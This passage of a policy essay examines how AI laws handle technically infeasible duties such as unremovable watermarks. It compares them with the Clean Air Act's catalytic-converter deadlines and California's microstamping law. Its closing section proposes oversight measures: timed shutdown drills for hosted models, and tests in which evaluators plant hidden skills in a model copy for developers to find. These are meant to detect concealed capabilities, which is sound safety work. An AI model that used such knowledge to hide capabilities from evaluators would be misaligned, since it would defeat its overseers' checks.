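The longer deadline for reporting incidents is an example of a change that technical feasibility does not explain. Legislators refused to extend the deadline to 15 days in 2024, but SB 53 allowed 15 days a year later, according to KQED. Companies could have sent a report within 72 hours in either year. After a veto, Wiener had an obvious political reason to offer easier terms, though he may also have accepted Anthropic's argument that a short deadline distracts the people dealing with the incident.

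### Whether infeasibility is a pretext

Some companies and trade associations have exaggerated their objections. In spring 2024, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce claimed that SB 1047 would stop developers from training frontier models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff corrected this, but the coalition repeated the claim in June in almost the same words. TechNet also wrongly claimed that no program could watermark text.

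Opposition also continued after legislators had removed the least feasible requirements. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added "flexibility and clarity" but still objected to the bill's basic approach. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate this area instead, according to Fortune (2024). Their continued opposition is weak evidence that the feasibility objections were a pretext, because these opponents stated their other reasons openly and could honestly have believed that the bill was both impossible to comply with and a bad idea.

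There is also good evidence that many objections were sincere, or at least correct. Committee staff, who had no product to protect, and the bill's sponsors, who wanted it to pass, accepted some of them. Anthropic proposed replacement wording and became more favourable to the bill when legislators adopted part of it. A company using infeasibility as an excuse would have had little reason to do either. Anthropic did have an interest in the result, since a law requiring safety plans would cost it less than a rival that had never written one. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates".

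The Consumer Technology Association opposed AB 853, California's bill on provenance data, because it would "legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available". The objection was partly right. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) found that some cameras and other recording devices had embedded such data for years, but that the technology for other recordings was still developing. The bill's author agreed to give device makers two more years.

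Legislators can judge a company's claim that a provision is infeasible without knowing the company's motives. They can ask which product would fail, which methods the company has tried and what wording it could comply with. A company that refuses to answer the last question probably objects to the provision's goal as well as its wording.

### One impossible clause rewritten six ways

Legislators have used six main kinds of revision, often several at once. Suppose a bill contains the clause "Every output shall carry a mark that cannot be removed." If somebody removed the mark from a single output, a regulator could use it to prove a violation, so every provider would be breaking the law.

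| Revision | New clause | What the regulator would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility qualifier | "To the extent technically feasible, every output shall carry a mark that cannot be removed." | A better method was available for that type of output, and the provider did not use it |
| Lower standard of care | "Providers shall take reasonable care to ensure that every output carries a mark that cannot be removed." | A reasonable provider would have done more |
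| Narrower scope | "Every image generated on a provider's own servers shall carry a mark that survives resizing and compression." | The image came from those servers and lost its mark after one of these edits |
| Disclosure | "Providers shall publish whether they mark their outputs and how well the marks resist removal." | The statement is missing or false |
| Delay | "From 2030, every output shall carry a mark that cannot be removed." | From 2030, the same as under the original clause |
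| Delegation | "Every output shall carry a mark that meets the national standard." | An output failed the standard's test |

The narrower clause is the easiest to enforce because an inspector can test it in a laboratory. It covers only images, and because people can remove marks from images too, it also lists the edits that a mark has to survive. It would work better with a pass rate, such as 99%, which an inspector could check on a sample of images. The clause would have no effect if providers moved their image generators out of its scope, for example by giving customers software to run on their own computers.

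A regulator can also narrow a law by interpreting it. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) treats single words, image captions and source code as outside the AI Act's marking rule. This makes the rule much more feasible for text. However, the Act contains no such exemptions, so a court could disagree.

Under a disclosure requirement, the dispute is about whether the provider describes its marking accurately, rather than about the marking itself. A provider could comply by truthfully publishing that it marks nothing. If a provider overstated its marking, the regulator would need access to the provider's tests to prove it.

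Delay helps only if a method is likely to arrive in time. It made sense for cameras, because some manufacturers already had the technology. It would not help with a mark that nobody can remove, because the mathematical obstacles will still exist in 2030. While a duty is delayed, it has no effect, and legislators may postpone it again.

Delegation leaves the technical decision to the people who write the standard. The regulator's job is simple once the standard exists. Until then, the duty requires nothing in practice, and if the standard is weak, it requires little even afterward. The EU's code on marking has some of these gaps. It generally requires two layers of marks, but the law firm Freshfields notes that one is enough for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. Slaughter and May, another law firm, adds that most of the code's requirements for making different companies' marks work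 together have not been developed yet.

The Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance, although companies may use other methods. A company that has not signed the code is expected to explain how its own methods satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's. In practice, the company has to produce evidence first, so it is harder for it to use a feasibility qualifier as an excuse by claiming that only its own engineers can know what is possible.

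### How courts and regulators read the qualifiers

The Commission's guidelines define a "technically feasible" solution as one that providers can implement with currently available technology, in the technical setting concerned. Providers do not have to use methods that are undeveloped or not on the market. But feasibility is "an objective notion" that does not depend on one provider's resources. If a free watermark survives compression, a start-up that attaches only metadata to its images cannot defend itself by saying it has too few engineers. The law firm Covington drew the same conclusion from the draft guidelines.

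Cost still matters in the EU, because the AI Act lists it separately from feasibility. The guidelines allow a simpler solution in a few cases where a better one would cost a lot and do little to prevent deception, such as a navigation system whose output cannot leave the car. American law can be stricter. In a 1981 case about cotton dust in textile mills, the US Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and held that the regulator did not have to weigh costs against benefits. But that case concerned a workplace safety law, so a California court would not have to read the state's marking law the same way.

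Developers of open-weight models could cite the reference to the "technical setting" to justify omitting a watermark that users could disable, though a regulator might reply that they could at least have included one that was on by default.

The Commission reads "state of the art" as an established level of technology that people in the field accept as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a more demanding standard in 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. It placed the state of the art at the front of technical development, so a method could count before most practitioners had accepted it. The AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which fits the Commission's reading better.

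Under the milder reading, a weak watermark may remain the accepted practice if every company keeps using it. The guidelines require providers to update their methods as the technology improves, but they do not specify how quickly, or how many companies must adopt a new method before the others have to follow.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in applying the "reasonable care" standard. In 1928, the captains of two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Few other tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution. The case, *The T.J. Hooper*, is still a standard authority on negligence. SB 1047 followed the same principle by making comparisons with other developers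 relevant but not conclusive.

Under the reasonable-care version of the marking clause, a provider could therefore lose a case even if its mark was as good as everyone else's. The regulator would need experts to show that a better mark was available and affordable, and that the provider knew or should have known about it. A radio was easy to buy in 1928, but if nobody sells a text watermark that survives paraphrasing, a provider can take reasonable care and still produce text whose mark disappears when somebody rewrites it.

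## When laws deliberately ask for technology that does not exist

Most infeasible duties get into a bill by mistake, but legislators write technology-forcing rules knowing that nobody can comply yet. They hope companies will invent a way to comply before the deadline. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 took this approach to car pollution, and it largely worked, though years late. California tried it with a 2007 handgun law, and gunmakers responded by withholding new semiautomatic models from the state.

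### Why a legislature might do this

Companies may have no commercial reason to develop a safeguard. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* recounts that in 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote that the government had to shape the market because individual buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars. A driver who paid extra would have breathed almost the same air as before. Watermarks have a similar problem because they mostly help people other than the customer.

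Carvão, a former IBM executive at Harvard's Kennedy School, makes the related argument that regulation is required to create incentives for research on containing catastrophic risks from AI (Carvão 2024). This argument supports such incentives for companies but does not go as far as justifying duties they cannot yet meet.

Companies also know more than regulators about what is possible, and they may prefer not to find out more. Once a carmaker builds an engine that meets a strict limit, the regulator can make that limit compulsory. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. At the time, federal limits could go no further than existing technology allowed. The official in charge had testified in 1967 that the state of the art "tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward, according to the D.C.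 Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

Feasibility qualifiers in AI laws can also discourage companies from developing better technology. Under the European Commission's guidelines on marking, companies need only use methods that are currently available, so a company that invents a better watermark may then have to use it.

Finally, a company loses little by calling a requirement impossible while legislators might still remove it. Once the requirement has a deadline and a penalty, the company has to find out whether it can comply.

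The main argument against technology-forcing is that legislators can guess wrong. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, warn that regulators need to understand both the technology and the industry's capacity to innovate, or they may force companies to develop something that costs too much or does not work. California, for example, had to scale back its 1990 rule on zero-emission vehicles when carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price. The National Academies describe the rule as overreach.

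### Car exhaust and the Clean Air Act

On 31 December 1970 Congress required new cars, starting with 1975 models, to emit 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

Congress knew that no carmaker had a proven way to meet the 1975 limits, so it let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend them for one year, but only if four conditions held. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. The company had to have made every good-faith effort to meet the limits, and it had to show that effective technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress asked to study the question, also had to have found none.

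Five companies applied in the spring of 1972. The most promising device was the catalytic converter, which sits in the exhaust system and uses a metal such as platinum to turn pollutants into less harmful gases. Carmakers and their suppliers had submitted results from 500 test vehicles with converters and other systems, and only one had met both limits. No car had covered 50,000 miles, the distance over which cars had to stay within the limits.

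The Academy concluded that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". It also thought that the larger manufacturers might meet the standards by 1975 if, among other things, owners could replace worn-out catalysts and buy fuel with very little lead, because lead damages catalysts. The EPA refused the suspension, and the companies sued.

In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, told the EPA to reconsider. The court ruled that technology did not have to be finished to count as "available", so the EPA could take likely progress into account. But its predictions had to be reasonable and could not rest on a "crystal ball". The court also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one, because so many jobs depended on the car industry.

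Two months later, EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension and set interim limits. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) gives the figures.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Federal limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim limits for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 |
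| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Limits Congress had set for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Carmakers could meet the limits for most states on most models by modifying their engines, but Ruckelshaus expected the California limits to require catalytic converters on every new passenger car. California accounted for about a tenth of US sales. He feared that if the whole industry switched at once, shortages of parts and faults in assembly could halt production, so he had companies learn on a smaller number of cars first.

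Every manufacturer still maintained that catalysts could not achieve the full reductions. Yet Ford and General Motors had proposed limits for California that they said would require catalysts on all their cars there. Ford made this offer less than three years after Iacocca's warning. The warning may still have been sincere, since engineers had learned a lot in the meantime, partly because of the deadline.

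Catalytic converters reached the market on 1975 models. The EPA also required these cars to use unleaded petrol, under rules introduced in 1974 (*Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*). But the full limits were delayed several more times. Congress eventually postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and relaxed the planned nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. The EPA later estimated that a 90% cut from pre-1970 levels added $746 to the cost of a car. Cars on the road today are 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

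The law set an emissions limit and let companies choose how to meet it. Honda and Toyo Kogyo (now Mazda) could therefore pursue their plans for cars with new types of engine that needed no catalyst. A rule requiring catalytic converters would have given them less reason to develop these engines.

It is harder to establish how much of the progress the law caused. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) studied patents on emission controls and concluded that the standards led companies to innovate. Patenting rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, when the government was not tightening the standards, and rose again in the 1990s. But patents on car safety followed much the same pattern, even though the main technology-forcing rule on safety failed.

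That rule required cars to protect front-seat passengers automatically from July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then gave up. Chrysler made airbags standard in its domestic cars in 1988, by which time customers were more willing to pay for safety. The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave attributed the difference between the results of this rule and the EPA's largely to credibility. The safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, whereas the EPA needed Congress for any delay beyond its one-year suspension. Lee and colleagues think Gerard and Lave gave too little weight to the technology, which carmakers had to develop with their suppliers. Both explanations seem plausible, and the comparison at least shows that patenting a safeguard is not enough to bring it into use.

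### California's microstamping law

Microstamping engraves a tiny code inside a gun, usually on the firing pin, so that each shot stamps the code onto the cartridge case. If police find the case at a crime scene, they can look up which gun fired it. In 2007 California required new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp their make, model and serial number from at least two places inside the gun. Models already on the state's list of approved handguns were exempt.

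The duty was to start in 2010 if the California Department of Justice certified that patents did not restrict the technology to one manufacturer. The department certified this in May 2013 but did not certify that the technology worked, as the state's lawyers later confirmed in court.

Gunmakers did not produce compliant models. California effectively stopped approving new semiautomatic pistols, and industry figures suggest that its list of approved handguns shrank by about half. Two other required features, meant to prevent accidental shots, were also obstacles, as the federal court order in *Renna v. Becerra* (2023) explains, but manufacturers said microstamping was the requirement nobody could meet.

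The National Shooting Sports Foundation, which represents the gun industry, asked the state courts to block the law. It relied on a maxim in California's Civil Code, "the law never requires impossibilities", which BSA also cited against the training data searches in AB 412. A lower court dismissed the case, but an appeals court would have let the industry present evidence that compliance was impossible.

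The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018). The court assumed for the sake of argument that nobody could comply, and held that this was no ground for striking down the law. Courts can use the maxim to interpret a statute and read in an exception where the legislature evidently did not mean a duty to apply, as California courts have done for people who could not possibly file a lawsuit on time. But they cannot use it to cancel the duty for everyone.

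The court also found that the microstamping law allowed no exceptions once the department had issued its certificate. Justice Ming Chin agreed with the result but not with this part. He pointed out that the certificate concerned only patents, so it could not have settled whether compliance was possible. He would have let courts excuse a company in a particular case.

The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional or whether the certificate was valid. Thirteen professors of environmental law had supported the state to protect the legislature's power to pass technology-forcing laws (Legal Planet's *Environmental Law Professors File Amicus Brief in Defense of Technology-Forcing*, 2017). AI companies in California should therefore raise an impossible clause with legislators while the bill is still in committee. Once it becomes law, they cannot count on a court to remove it just because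 compliance is impossible.

In 2023 a federal judge temporarily blocked the requirement on different grounds, finding that it probably violated the constitutional right to bear arms (Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California Law*, 2023). That September California replaced it with SB 452. From 1 January 2028, the new law will require dealers to ensure that newly made semiautomatic pistols can microstamp, but only if the state's Department of Justice finds that the technology is viable and that either the components are available at reasonable prices or buyers have a choice of pistols that include them.

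The California Department of Justice found microstamping technology viable in July 2025 and has until July 2027 to decide whether it is available, according to the department's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*. The department was supposed to fund or contract with a licensed producer by 1 July 2026. Edwards (2026), in *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?*, noted a month later that the department had announced no such deal and that the law sets no penalty for missing the date.

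In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent Congress a much less favourable assessment. NIST reviewed the research but did no tests of its own, and it found "significant disagreement" about whether the technology was viable. Some codes were still legible after 2,500 shots, but results varied with the gun and the ammunition, and nobody had run a large independent blind study. Cost estimates ranged from $3 to more than $200 per gun (CAT Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol*).

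The letter also warned that an owner can file the code off or fit an unmarked firing pin, and the gun will still work. NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026) quotes this passage at length. NRA-ILA is a gun-rights lobby, but the weakness is real. It does not contradict California's finding, because the department asked whether a firing pin can stamp a readable code, which may be possible even if a criminal can remove the code in a few minutes. Legislators who ask whether a watermark is "feasible" also need to distinguish between whether it can be applied and whether it is hard to remove.

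California has since used a conditional design again, in a new law meant to stop 3D printers from making guns. *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the law's main duty cannot start until ASTM, a standards organisation, acts.

### What separated the two laws

Comparing these few laws suggests five conditions under which technology-forcing is likely to work, but they are not an established legal test.

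| Condition | Clean Air Act, 1970 | Microstamping law, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Grams per mile in a set test | A code on every cartridge case, with no pass rate in the statute |
| Plausible technical path | Catalysts were improving, and one test car had met both limits by 1972 | One company's patented method, which owners could defeat with a file |
| Few, capable firms | A handful of large carmakers with specialist suppliers | Gunmakers that could keep selling older models |
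| Credible deadline with a release valve | 1975, with a one-year suspension if the evidence justified it | A start date that depended on patents, not on whether the method worked |
| Tolerable result if the technology never arrived | Weaker limits for longer | No new pistol models |

The companies' incentives probably mattered as much as the technology. A carmaker that could not meet the limits risked losing the whole American market for new cars, whereas a gunmaker that ignored microstamping could still sell its approved models in California and its new ones in other states. If one gunmaker had built a compliant pistol, the state might have found it easier to argue that the others could too.

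The last two conditions depend on each other. Few people would have believed a threat to stop all car production in 1975, and the D.C. Circuit was unwilling to risk a shutdown. The interim limits were less demanding, so the EPA could enforce them. In the microstamping case, people disagreed about whether the fallback was tolerable. The gun industry called the law a "backdoor" ban, while someone who wanted fewer handguns on sale might not have objected to the result. A technology-forcing rule is a poor way to settle such a disagreement, because legislators can vote for the technology without admitting that they are also voting for the ban.

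### Applying the conditions to AI

Companies can already shut down the models they host, so a technology-forcing rule would have to require something harder. It could require a company to stop every running copy within 15 minutes in a yearly drill, or to cut off one group of users without affecting the rest, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026. An inspector could measure both, and the few companies that run frontier models have the money and engineers to work on them. If a company never developed a precise cut-off, it could still shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did. Extending the rule to downloaded models would repeat the microstamping mistake, since a user can remove a software switch as easily as a gun owner can change a firing pin.

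Durable marks on images are perhaps the best candidate for such a law. Some watermarks already survive compression and added noise, so developers are further along than carmakers were in 1972. Legislators could require a set share of marks to survive harder edits, such as cropping, rotation and screenshots, by a future date, and cap the rate of false positives, rather than demand a mark that nobody can ever remove. They could let an independent technical body recommend a one-year delay, and require only the best existing marks if progress stalled. The rule should start with large companies that run their own generators, because a student who publishes an image model has neither a research budget nor control over other people's copies.

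A requirement to prove that a dangerous capability is absent clearly meets only one of the conditions, that the developers are few and capable. Catastrophic risk has no standard unit like the grams per mile used for car emissions, and a test that finds no dangerous capability would not prove that none exists. If developers could never produce the proof, the rule would ban new frontier models. Some people want such a ban, and a legislature that agrees could pass one openly.

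Legislators could instead force developers to improve their tests. For example, an independent evaluator could train a harmless but well-hidden skill into a copy of a model, and the developer's testers would have to find it without knowing what it was. The evaluator could repeat this with many skills and count how often the testers succeeded. Developers could work to improve their score, and a regulator could raise the pass mark as they did. A high score would not prove that a model was safe, because a real capability might be harder to find than a planted one.
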